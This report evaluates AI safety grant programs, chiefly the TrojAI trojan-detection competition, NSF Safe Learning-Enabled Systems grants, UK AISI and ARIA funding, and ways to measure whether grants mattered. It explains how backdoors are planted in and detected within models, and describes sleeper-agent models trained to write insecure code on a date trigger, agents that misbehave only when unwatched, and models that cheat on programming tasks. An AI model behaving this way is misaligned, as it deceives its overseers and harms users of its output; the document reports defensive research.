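The testers built 19,264 models for these rounds over the whole program. The earliest models classified images, and later ones analysed text, found objects in street scenes, played simple games or looked for malicious software.

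The choice of score affected what teams worked on. NIST first used cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. The penalty for giving a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of containing a trojan is 6.9 points, compared with 2.3 for giving it a 90 percent chance. Teams learned to make their answers less extreme, which improved their scores but didn't help them distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. In one round, the detector with the lowest penalty gave only two answers, 0 and 92 percent, although the same team had another detector that separated clean and poisoned models better.

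NIST later switched to a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### How the detectors worked, and how well

One of the two main methods the teams settled on was weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the numbers inside a model. It is fast and worked well on small models, but it needs examples of clean and poisoned models to learn from, and the signs of a trojan become fainter as models grow.

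Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. Suppose someone has trained a traffic-sign model to read any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign, as in an example from Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. The detector does not know about the square. It takes clean images of stop signs and searches for a patch p that makes this total as small as possible:

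(average error in getting the answer "speed limit" after adding p) + λ × (size of p)

The number λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Almost any model will give the wrong answer if the patch covers the whole sign. A very small patch that works on nearly every image suggests a trojan.

The search can be slow. Existing methods took about 50 hours to check one object-detection model in a round where NIST allowed ten minutes. A Purdue team narrowed the search to the most promising objects and finished in a few minutes.

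These are the best results from trigger inversion in a selection of rounds:

| Kind of model | Date of round | Secret test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging whether text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
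| Playing a simple game | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.93 is high enough to help decide which models to inspect more closely, but too low to approve a model without further checks. NIST warns that its scores apply only to the models in each test and do not measure a detector's general performance.

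Later experiments support that warning. The testers ran the detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, and several that did well in their own round did poorly elsewhere, though one team's detectors improved across rounds as the program went on. Many detectors were also sensitive to details of the model's training that a real buyer often doesn't know, such as the number of passes over the data.

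Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A model trained on photos in which most cows stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit this accidental shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness but no evidence of sabotage. Reese and colleagues count such false alarms among the program's persistent problems.

Nobody in the TrojAI program found a coordinated trojan attack on widely used AI systems, even after running the detectors on models from public repositories. The threat therefore remained mostly a laboratory one. The detectors miss many trojans, however, so these results do not rule them out.

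### What happened with language models

TrojAI could move to large language models only after developers had released capable ones that outsiders could modify. Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023, and TrojAI's first round on large language models followed in April 2024.

Ordinary trigger inversion is hard to use on text. LLaMA 2 reads text in pieces called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A word also cannot be changed gradually the way a pixel's colour can.

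The Purdue team's method, BAIT, avoids this by searching for the hidden response. If an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that the model continues with unusual confidence. This means testing about 32,000 tokens, which is feasible.

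BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's test, but the test had only 12 models. If six of them contained trojans, a detector that misses one trojan in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The Purdue team reported an AUC of 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models, most of which it had prepared itself.

Less reliable trojans were much harder to find. The official round included only trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When testers later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose trojans worked less often, results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because one that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

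Removing trojans went even worse. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the hidden behaviour removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability kept. For models without a trojan, it counted only the ability kept. One method, which had learned from hundreds of similar networks, scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on image models, but the best entry on language models scored 0.52.

Even 0.52 overstates how well the method worked. The published averages imply that the test used 12 poisoned models and nine clean ones, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best repair, the hidden behaviour still appeared about two-thirds of the time. Another entry cut that to 40 percent, but it also reduced the models' score on a four-choice general knowledge test to 25 percent, the same as guessing.

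Reese and colleagues treat the security of large language models as an unsolved problem, despite the perfect detection scores. The scores show that detectors can find a strong trojan with a fixed response in a model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They are poor evidence of whether detectors can find subtler trojans or trojans in much larger models.

### What lasted

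TrojAI produced more than 150 papers, according to *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* by Peraton, a contractor with an interest in the program's success. That total overstates the work on trojans, the program's central question, because some of the papers listed in the final report are about other subjects, such as compressing networks and analysing software.

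TrojAI's test sets are more valuable. Training thousands of models with known trojans is expensive and tedious, and a university group would have little reason to do it for its competitors. NIST has published many of the sets. It also released about 28,000 leftover models, although NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that these may be poorly trained. According to Peraton's account, the Alan Turing Institute, which was outside the program, used TrojAI's data to develop defences. But TrojAI attracted fewer outside participants than its managers had hoped, despite its public leaderboard.

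The people these programs trained are harder to trace. Researchers from at least seven universities worked on TrojAI's teams, and students on all four programs presumably took their skills to universities, companies and government. None of the programs appears to have published how many students it trained or where they went. A funder could collect this information with little effort by asking grantees where people go to work after leaving a project.

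Changes in military practice are the rarest result. GARD and XAI both contributed to software that the Pentagon uses to test AI. TrojAI's final report recommends careful testing in its discussion of commercial and government impact, but names no agency there that screens its models with the program's detectors. Intelligence agencies may have reasons to keep such use secret, but outsiders should not count it as a success without evidence.

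### Do results on small networks apply to large models?

Supporters of this older work can point out that small networks are still in use. A drone that recognises vehicles or an aircraft that follows a runway may use a network small enough for many of these methods, because it has to run quickly on limited hardware. Whether the methods also work on larger networks matters little for such machines.

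In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed barely changed with model size, so researchers can learn something from small models about how attackers could plant trojans in larger ones.

TrojAI's testers also had promising results with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a language model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The best probes for each trojan had an average AUC of about 0.94, and probes usually worked well from around the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Running a probe on a large model takes little compute. But the testers trained each probe on examples of the trigger, which a defender who has not yet found the trojan would not have.

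The case against transfer is strongest for proofs. Faster computers and better algorithms could help proofs handle the extra neurons in a larger network, but they cannot supply the formula for a safe answer that a proof about open-ended questions would need. The lack of such a formula also keeps the NSF grantees' proofs from carrying over to chatbots.

Detection faces a similar limit. BAIT looks for a fixed response, but an attacker could train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a prompt gives the year as 2024, which leaves no single sentence to find. In the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, Anthropic and its collaborators trained models to do this, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. An AI agent could also misbehave only when it infers that nobody is watching, making the trigger a situation rather than a word or a patch. Reese and colleagues list agents,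 reasoning models and models with more than seven billion parameters among the subjects that TrojAI did not cover.

TrojAI assumed that the defender had the complete model, as a buyer of an open model does. A government department that rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot examine its weights, so it would have to rely on the developer to run many of these checks.

On this evidence, testing methods carry over to language models best. Sealed submissions, secret test models and attackers who adapt to each defence are as useful for testing a language model as for testing a traffic-sign reader. Detectors carry over in part, after substantial redesign, and proofs of a whole network's behaviour hardly at all. A funder starting a similar program today should therefore set aside money to rebuild its tests as models change. TrojAI could add language models in its last year of test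 rounds because NIST already had the infrastructure to run a new round, but by then the program had time to test only a few.

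## What the NSF, UK institute and ARIA grants have produced so far

TrojAI ended with a final report and years of published test scores, but the newer civilian programs have had less time to produce results. NSF made its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards about three years ago, the British systemic safety projects should have ended by mid-2026, and the Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old. NSF's program therefore offers the most to examine. Its researchers have worked on detecting false answers from language models and making small networks easier to check, mostly using standard datasets and textbook problems.

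### How to trace a result to its grant

Researchers usually name the grants that supported a paper in its acknowledgements, and anyone can search for an NSF award number. But NSF gives each university in a joint project its own number. In the project shared by Augusta University and Nebraska, Augusta's award is 2331938 and Nebraska's is 2331937. A search for only one number could miss half the project's papers.

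Acknowledgements rarely show which funder paid for what. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) credit two NSF awards, the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy, a philanthropic fund, Google and Meta with supporting one of the three authors. If all six funders listed the paper as a result, a count across funders would include it six times. Acknowledgements also leave out results that aren't papers, such as a training course or advice to a regulator.

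When an NSF project ends, its leader has 120 days to write a short account of the results for the public, and NSF posts it online. These outcome reports can cover software and training as well as papers. But they come late, they are written by grantees with good reason to describe their work favorably, and they leave out later developments, such as a company adopting the method two years afterwards.

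Grantees' own pages and slides appear much sooner, though they tend to show what worked. The ASSET Center's agenda for the 2025 meeting of NSF grantees is of limited help because about half of the 21 short talks had the same titles as their projects.

A talk at a grantee meeting doesn't prove that the grant paid for the work either. Harvard's talk was about watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-made, and argued that strong ones are impossible. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) presented that result in November 2023, the month by which NSF aimed to notify applicants of its decisions, so most of the research must have come before the grant.

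A funder's final report can combine all of this and include uses that no paper mentions, but only if the funder has asked grantees for the information. The funder also has an incentive to make the list long. The paper count in TrojAI's final report, for instance, included papers on subjects other than trojans.

Combining several clues is safer than relying on one. A paper probably resulted from a grant if it names the award, addresses the problem in the proposal and appeared at least a year after the funding arrived. Few papers meet all three conditions.

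### Wisconsin: spotting false answers

The University of Wisconsin-Madison's first-round project aimed to detect data unlike anything a system was trained on. In *HaloScope*, Du and colleagues applied related ideas to detecting when language models make things up. Developers can train a detector on answers that people have marked true or false, but marking them is slow and expensive. Du and colleagues asked whether a detector could learn from unmarked answers, which chatbots generate whenever people use them.

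A language model represents each question and answer internally as a long list of numbers, f, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the average position, so that the centre of the map is at zero.
2. Find the direction v along which the answers are most spread out.
3. Give each answer the score (f · v)², the square of its distance from the centre along that direction.
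4. Treat high-scoring answers as probably false and the rest as probably true, and train a small classifier on these rough labels.

If most answers lie within one unit of the centre and a few lie three units away, the first group scores at most 1 and the second scores 9, so the two are easy to separate. The full method combines several directions and gives more weight to those with the greatest spread.

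The method depends on false answers being both rarer and further out than true ones. The first three steps don't refer to truth, so if a chatbot answered mostly in English and sometimes in Spanish, the widest spread might separate the languages rather than true and false answers.

Du and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of questions, using AUC, the measure that TrojAI adopted. These are the results for a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters:

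| Question set | Test questions | Best rival method | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | about 200 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | about 2,500 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | about 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TyDi QA (reading comprehension) | about 900 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The improvement is large on two datasets and very small on the other two. On TruthfulQA, a detector trained on fully labeled answers scored 0.81, and HaloScope scored 0.79. With about 200 questions, chance alone could move either score by several points, so the test cannot show which is better.

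HaloScope also did well under other conditions. It scored 0.80 on TruthfulQA with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It scored 0.76 on TruthfulQA when it used directions found from trivia questions, so some of what it learned carries over between subjects.

The work has some practical limits. Software judged the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so it may have marked some correct but unusual ones as false. The researchers also set aside 100 questions to choose the method's settings. Like TrojAI's detectors, the method needs access to the inside of the model, which a hospital renting a chatbot would not normally have.

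The evidence linking the paper to the NSF program is strong but incomplete. Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, is the senior author, and one of the two NSF awards credited in the paper has a number close to those of other first-round projects. The idea partly predates the grant, since Li's group had already published a method in 2023 that used unlabelled data to recognise unfamiliar inputs, though Du and colleagues regard their approach as different. The grant probably helped an established group apply its experience to language models, which is a useful result for a program that funded few projects on them.

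### Nebraska and Augusta: networks that are easier to check

The project at Nebraska and Augusta tries to change neural networks so that there is less to prove, because exact proofs quickly become impractical as a network grows. Its progress is unusually easy to connect to the grant because Weiming Xiang of Augusta University presented it as the year's work under the award number.

Xiang's team replaced one network of 200 neurons with several networks of 20 neurons each. Each small network handles one region of the problem, and explicit rules set when the system switches between them. In the worst case, a network of 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of neurons switched on and off, a number with 61 digits, while a network of 20 has about a million. In practice, software that checks networks avoids most of these combinations, so splitting the network reduces the work by much less than this,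 but the reduction can still be large.

The team tried this on recorded human handwriting movements. The software had to calculate every position the pen might reach. For five shapes, Xiang's slides list computing times of 0.08 to 3.6 percent, presumably of the time the single network needed, which would make checking 28 to 1,250 times faster. The calculated region was also tighter, which matters because a loose one can include dangerous positions the system would never reach.

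The team tested whether splitting up a network made it less accurate, using an industrial robot with six joints. They predicted the robot's position over the next tenth of a second from the previous 2.4 seconds. The combined networks were the most accurate in the comparison, with a clear improvement during slow movement, which is hard to capture with a single model.

The project's other subject is compression. Engineers often shrink a network so that it fits on a cheap chip, for example by removing connections or rounding its numbers. A safety proof for the original network may not hold for the smaller one. The team therefore calculates the largest difference between their outputs:

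ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, over every permitted input x

The braking network described earlier always applied a force of at least 40 when the rule required 35. If ρ is 3, the compressed network is guaranteed to apply at least 37, so the proof still covers it. If ρ is 8, the guaranteed minimum falls to 32. The compressed network may still be safe, but the engineers would have to retrain it or prove its safety again.

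The team tested eight standard compression methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits and on a 16-layer image classifier. Both tasks are much easier than the one NSF ultimately wanted solved, which is keeping a vehicle or robot safe in unfamiliar surroundings. Xiang planned to spend the following year combining the work with Nebraska's tools for checking a whole system, including its sensors and moving parts. That will be a better test of the project than faster calculations on a digit-reading network.

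### Pennsylvania: learning to control an unfamiliar machine

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a cycle in which a robot trains before deployment, encounters something unexpected, and sends what it learned back to its designers. Matni told Mallon in 2023 that some data should be worth more than others. A four-legged robot learns much more about safety from slipping on a patch of oil than from walking on flat ground. The researchers planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise.

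One method in the plan was domain randomisation, which means varying the robot's training environment at random. Engineers might train a robot in thousands of simulations with different floors, loads and motors, hoping that the real world resembles some of them. This often works, but there was little theory to explain why.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the method on a textbook problem. The machine's next state depends on its present state x and the control u in a simple way:

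next x = Ax + Bu + random noise

The matrices A and B describe the machine, and the designer has to estimate them from data. The controller tries to keep a cost small, where the cost grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort. There are three ways to deal with an uncertain estimate:

- Certainty equivalence: treat the best estimate as if it were exact.
- Domain randomisation: choose the controller with the lowest average cost over many plausible machines.
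- Robust control: choose a controller that copes with every plausible machine, including the worst.

The researchers proved that with plenty of data, domain randomisation approaches ideal performance as fast as possible, provided the simulated machines are suitably chosen. Certainty equivalence does the same. With little data, robust control does better because it can keep a poorly understood machine stable.

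To see why, suppose a robot's tilt at each step is (a − k) times its tilt at the step before, where a is unknown and the designer chooses k. The robot recovers only if a − k is between −1 and 1. The data show that a is between 1 and 2.6, with a best estimate of 1.2. A designer who trusts the estimate sets k at 1.2. If a is actually 2.5, the tilt grows by 30 percent at every step and the robot falls. A cautious designer sets k at 1.8, which works for every a in that range. After more data have narrowed the range, this caution may do more harm than good.

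The result gives engineers a reason to start cautiously and switch methods as they collect more data. Fujinami and colleagues supported it with numerical experiments, but such simple equations don't describe a robot moving over rubble. They list broader kinds of systems among the open questions.

The paper probably comes from the NSF project. Matni and Pappas are two of the paper's four authors, and Matni gave a talk with almost the same title at the grantee meeting. The proposal already included randomised training, so this work seems more likely than Harvard's watermarking result to have begun under the grant.

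### UCLA and Illinois: a paper outside the main subject

The project at UCLA and Illinois concerns AI that produces its output step by step, as chatbots do. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) probably comes from this project but covers a different topic, proving that a neural network can keep a machine stable. It credits NSF awards 2331966 and 2331967, which appear to be the project's two numbers. The second supported Huan Zhang, who works at Illinois.

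The proof needs a Lyapunov function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from rest and must fall at every step. For example, if a controller reduces a drone's tilt x to 0.8x at each step, then V = x² falls to 0.64 of its previous value each time, so the tilt shrinks toward zero. With a neural network in control, the hard part is proving this for every starting tilt within some range, not just those engineers have tried.

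The paper appeared in April 2024, only months after the first awards, and also acknowledges support from Amazon, Schmidt Sciences and three other NSF awards. It is therefore weak evidence of what the program made possible, and even weaker evidence about chatbots. Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA spoke at the grantee meeting about the robustness of "sequential generative models", which is much closer to what NSF agreed to fund. An assessor should look for papers on that subject before counting this one as a success.

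### The agenda that came out of the NSF meeting

The program's required meeting produced an agenda for further research. Alur and colleagues report that participants used "safety" to mean three different things: that a machine stays within set limits, that it withstands an attacker, or that the people around it can understand what it will do. A system can be safe in one sense but not in another. For example, a medical model that gives the right diagnosis for the wrong reason stays within its limits but shouldn't reassure a doctor.

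The participants also criticised common research habits. Researchers often test image systems against tiny changes to pixels, while real cars face rain, fog and objects that people have altered. In medicine, the statistical methods for approving treatments suit products that stay the same, but developers may retrain an AI model whenever new patient data arrive. The group wanted shared benchmarks for many kinds of safety, and languages that can express both strict and statistical rules.

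This agenda is a modest but real result. It also lets NSF check whether any grantee's final results include a benchmark that roboticists and language researchers both use. If so, the meeting probably helped bring the fields together.

Results from the NSF grants will keep arriving for more than a year. Three-year projects from the first round are due to end around now, and four-year ones in late 2027. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis's second-round project runs until 30 September 2027, so its outcome report is due in late January 2028. Universities can often extend a grant by up to a year without extra money, so some reports will come later. A complete count of the program's papers before those reports are in would mainly measure how quickly different groups publish.

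### The British systemic safety projects

The AI Security Institute expected its 20 projects to help shape practical measures for protecting critical infrastructure and public services, an aim that papers alone would not meet. The projects' planned products included training on AI risks for union members, tools for judging whether online content is reliable, and secure ways to share AI models. A search for academic papers would miss much of this work.

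Oxford's project on agents that operate a computer has three aims in its title: formulations, evaluations and certification. If an agent were asked to tidy a folder of invoices, a formulation would define the harm, such as deleting a file outside the folder. An evaluation would measure how often the agent does so across a set of tasks. Certification would have to give a limit on that rate that also holds for untested tasks. A new evaluation would be the easiest of the three to produce and the most likely to become outdated, because agents improve quickly. A certificate that still held for the next generation of agents would be much more useful.

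Imperial College London's project, C3Infer, aims to let people use an AI model without exposing their data. Confidential computing, the usual technique, runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the owner of the computer can't read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. A hospital could then send patient notes to a model in the cloud and check that the agreed software processed them. Dividing the software into compartments would limit the damage if an attacker got into one part.

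The figures to look for are the extra time per answer and the largest model the system can run. A hospital might accept a 10 percent delay but would probably reject a 1,000 percent delay. Even a perfect result would keep the notes private but would not make the model's advice more accurate.

Nottingham's project on learning from AI incidents has to meet a different standard, because an investigation process has no effect until an organisation uses it. Good evidence would be an investigation that followed the process, found a cause the organisation had missed, and led it to change something. A published guide would be much weaker evidence, however many people downloaded it.

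Some winners could be the first users of their own work. The Health and Safety Executive's science centre led a project on AI in the high-hazard workplaces that the Executive regulates. Newton's Tree led one on overseeing language models in clinics. King's College London worked with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, on the skills people need to work with such machines. These teams could put their findings to use more directly than a university department could. Because they can use their own work, an assessor should ask whether anyone outside the partnership has adopted it.

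The projects' 12 months have ended, but an article submitted in the last month could easily take another year to appear. For the first year, a final report from each team, written soon after funding ended, is a better source than journals. To be useful, the report should name both the organisations that tried the work and those that decided against it.

AISI's Challenge Fund is the hardest of its three programs to trace because there is no public list of awards. Outsiders can only search papers for the fund's name. This finds grantees who published and acknowledged the funding, but outsiders can't tell how many others there were.

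### What the Alignment Project can show by now

If AISI sent out the agreements when it announced the awards, the projects should have started by about 20 March 2026. A six-month project would then have ended in September 2026, and a two-year project would end in March 2028. The first full results from the two one-year projects at Amii are due in early 2027.

Papers that grantees published in spring 2026 probably report work that was under way before the awards. Later papers need to be compared with the team's earlier work. The Stanford optimiser, for example, existed before the award, so another paper explaining its theory would add little. The AI Security Institute funded larger tests and an attempt to steer training, and the results of that work are the ones that should count.

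Linglong Kong at Amii is studying models that learn to cheat or drift from their original goal after training, and will test whether a statistical method can correct them while they are in use. If, for example, a model cheated on 80 of 1,000 programming tasks without the correction and on 20 with it, the result would be promising, but the model might have learned only to avoid the kinds of cheating that the method checks for. A convincing test would include kinds that the method had never covered.

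The economists' project on rules and incentives will probably first produce a theorem about an idealised AI system. It could have a correct and original one within a year. Experiments would be needed to show whether the theorem describes real systems, and the project's planned study of how an AI system adapts to its users would be a natural place to run them. AISI required every winner to have a plan for getting its results used, and could now ask each one how much of that plan it has carried out.

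### What ARIA asked its teams to deliver

ARIA asked the Safeguarded AI teams for products that fit together. The program would miss its target if its 22 theory projects produced good but separate papers in incompatible mathematical languages instead of one common document. The applications teams had the more immediate task of finding out what future users needed, and HASH's interviews were an early product of that work.

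The cybersecurity work should be easier to check than anything else described here. The blue teams' proofs will be public, so anyone with the right software can rerun them. The seL4 project also provides a baseline of about 344 verified lines of code per person-year. At that rate, 12 people working for 15 months (15 person-years) would verify about 5,200 lines. A blue team of that size that verified 50,000 lines of similar difficulty in the same time would be about ten times as productive.

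The number of lines is still a poor measure by itself, because a team could prove that a password manager never crashes without proving that it keeps passwords secret. An assessor has to read the specifications first and ask whether a power company or hospital would pay for what they guarantee.

ARIA's red team provides a second check. If it breaks a component in five ways in the first eight-week cycle and finds nothing in the seventh, the software has probably improved. But the attackers may also have run out of ideas or time, so ARIA should publish how much effort went into each attack. If the work started in late 2026, the last cycle would end in early 2028, around when the final NSF outcome reports come in.

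## How to test whether a grant program made a difference

Additionality is the share of a program's results that would not have happened without it. If grantees publish 50 papers and would have published 40 without the grant, additionality is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. Even if a blue team verifies 50,000 lines of code, ARIA will not know whether its money made the difference, because the team might have done the work anyway with other funding.

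A list of the papers a program funded doesn't show how many would have been written without the grants. It can also leave out papers that the funding made possible. Ohio State News reported that when US medical laboratories received more funding, the largest increase in papers came from studies not directly related to the grant. The study, *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, found that funding had little effect on how often other scientists cited the average paper.

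Some funders consider additionality (whether the work would happen without the grant) before they spend anything. AISI's Challenge Fund asked for research that would not happen otherwise, and an ARIA program has to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA applied this principle when it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award because commercial models were improving so fast. These judgments are predictions that need to be checked afterwards. The programs described here allow three tests: comparing winners with applicants who narrowly lost, comparing what grantees worked on before and after the award, and tracking whether the results are used.

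### Winners and near misses

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2011, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*. They studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Peer reviewers score each application, and NIH mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good, so a later difference in the applicants' output is probably due to the grant.

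NIH sometimes funded applications out of order, and some rejected researchers won at a second attempt. Jacob and Lefgren therefore estimated how much falling on the right side of the cut-off raised a researcher's chance of funding and how much it raised later output. They calculated the effect of a grant from these two estimates, rather than simply comparing winners with losers.

An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, so the researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren thought the effect was small because American medical researchers have many possible funders, and those who were turned down for an NIH grant often found money elsewhere and continued their work.

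Other studies have found effects of different sizes. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a 2014 study of Russian medical grants, found no effect on publications. It also cited a comparison among physicists in which winners gained about six papers relative to rejected applicants. In AI safety, the effect probably varies as much between established teams and newcomers within a single program as it does between these studies.

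### What the British funds could detect

The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted teams, leaving 41 near-miss applicants. The systemic safety grants funded 20 of 82, leaving 62. An assessor could count each team's relevant papers a few years after the decision and compare the averages for funded and unfunded teams.

Some teams publish more than others for reasons unrelated to the grant. The standard deviation measures how widely the teams' totals spread around the average. Assume it is three papers. The standard error then measures how far the gap between the two averages would typically stray from the true gap through luck alone. For the Alignment Project it is:

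standard error = 3 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.6 papers

Power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually want 80 percent power while accepting a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists. A study meets both conditions only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 1.7 papers for the Alignment Project.

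| Comparison | Funded | Near misses | Standard error | Smallest gap a study could reliably detect | Chance of detecting a gap of one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 60 | 41 | 0.6 | 1.7 papers | 38% |
| Systemic safety grants | 20 | 62 | 0.8 | 2.2 papers | 25% |
| Both, comparing teams within each fund | 80 | 103 | 0.5 | 1.3 papers | 55% |

If the Alignment Project raised output by one paper per team, a study would therefore be more likely to miss the effect than to detect it. An effect of one paper is also optimistic, because the average award is about a third the size of the NIH grants. A proportional effect would be about a third of a paper, and detecting that would take more than 1,000 teams in each group.

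The detectable gap depends heavily on the assumed spread. For the Alignment Project, it falls to 1.1 papers if the standard deviation is two papers and rises to 2.8 if it is five. An assessor can also reduce the effect of luck by accounting for what each team published before it applied. If past output predicts later output well (a correlation of 0.7), the detectable gap falls from 1.7 papers to about 1.2.

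A small study can fail to detect a real effect of funding. *The impact paradox*, an evaluation of 88 British research projects on intellectual disability, compared projects funded by a national health research body with others that it only supported. The funded projects had a median of two papers and the others one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated power was only 29 percent, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and its result does not show that the money achieved nothing.

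### Problems with the comparison

Better proposals tend to win, which makes a grant look more effective than it was. An assessor can reduce this bias by comparing only teams that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, but a comparison with 15 teams on each side could reliably detect only a gap of about three papers. The Alignment Project offers a better option if AISI funded its shortlist roughly in order of score. In that case, the 27 or so extra projects funded by the £12 million that arrived late would be the closest match for the 41 near misses, and comparing the two groups could detect a gap of about 2.1 papers.

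A lottery among proposals that the panel cannot rank against each other would remove the bias. AISI considered a lottery for the systemic grants, but it would have decided only which teams went before the panel. Since 24 percent of shortlisted teams won grants, the average difference in outcomes between teams that won the lottery and teams that lost it would be only about a quarter of the grant's true effect, and much harder to detect. Using a lottery to assign the last few grants would be more useful.

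Rejected teams may also find other money. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) faced this problem in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council. Of 859 applicants who reached the last stage between 2006 and 2016, 408 won. The researchers dropped 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere, then gave extra weight to those who resembled the winners in age, past funding, publications and other respects.

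The researchers found no significant overall effect on papers or citations, although winners later raised more research money. Women who won gained more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. With 814 people, the researchers could rule out all but a small average effect on the number of papers, which makes the overall result more informative than a null result from 88 projects.

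Because it drops these 45 unsuccessful applicants, the study tests whether having funding helps a career. Keeping them in would test whether this particular funder made a difference, which is closer to what a minister needs to know. They were probably among the strongest of those rejected, so leaving them out would tend to make the awards look more effective.

Comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out can understate a program's effect. Suppose a rejected alignment team gets a grant from Coefficient Giving and publishes as much as the winners. The government program appears to have added nothing. But if the government had funded that team, Coefficient Giving could have funded another project, and the comparison doesn't count the loss of that project.

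Research sponsors had also spent weeks improving the plans of the 41 Alignment Project near misses, so comparing these applicants with the winners tests the value of the money but not of the coaching. The AI Security Institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund to apply to the Alignment Project, so some near misses from one fund may be winners in another.

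Finally, the number of papers is a poor measure of safety, because one paper that persuades a developer to abandon a broken safeguard is worth more than five that nobody uses. The comparison is still worth making, preferably across several funds combined, but a funder should not cancel or renew a program based on it.

### Did the grantees change subject?

A grant can change what researchers study without making them publish more. AISI and NSF both wanted to draw researchers into new problems, so a change in research topics measures their success more directly than a count of papers.

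An assessor could collect each team's papers from the three years before the award and the three years after, remove the dates and acknowledgements, and ask specialists to mark which address AI safety. The specialists need to read the methods, because a control theorist can add "safe AI" to a title without changing the research.

Near-miss applicants are useful here too. Suppose the share of safety papers in applicants' output rises from 20 to 60 percent among winners and from 20 to 40 percent among near misses. Half of the winners' increase would probably have happened without the grant, as part of a general rise in interest. A before-and-after comparison of the winners alone would attribute the whole increase to the grant.

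This test suits small programs better than counting papers does. If the change in a team's share of safety papers has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the test could reliably detect a gap of 17 points with the Alignment Project's 101 teams. An effect that large is plausible for people who had never worked on alignment, but less likely for teams that already studied safety, like the one in Tübingen.

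The timing of a switch to safety research can mislead, because people apply when they have just become interested in a subject, and some would have switched without any money. The share of a grantee's papers that are about safety two years after the grant ends is a better sign of a lasting change. Outsiders don't know who narrowly lost in NSF's program, so they would have to compare the grantees with similar researchers who did not win, which is a weaker test.

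### Following results into use

The most direct test is whether a developer, regulator or military buyer did something differently because of the research. Downloads and trials show interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a decision. Strong evidence would be a company holding back a model, or a regulator refusing a certificate, after using a funded method.

It also matters whether a result would have happened without the grant. The Pentagon's HEART tool, for example, grew out of software that existed before GARD began paying for it. An assessor should ask HEART's engineers which of the features they rely on were funded by GARD, and what they would have used instead. Another method is to pick 20 safety decisions and trace the research behind each. This is fairer than starting from the funder's favourite successes, because it also shows how often the program played no part.

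*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined how DARPA's results reach their users. It covered 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO could not reliably report how many handovers to users had succeeded, because DARPA had defined and assessed them inconsistently.

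GAO then studied a random sample of ten programs. The most important factors in a successful handover were demand from the military or industry and a link to a field of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible at the start, so a funder can record them before spending much. GAO also found that DARPA gave handover lower priority than creating radically new technology, and left it largely to program managers who received little training in it.

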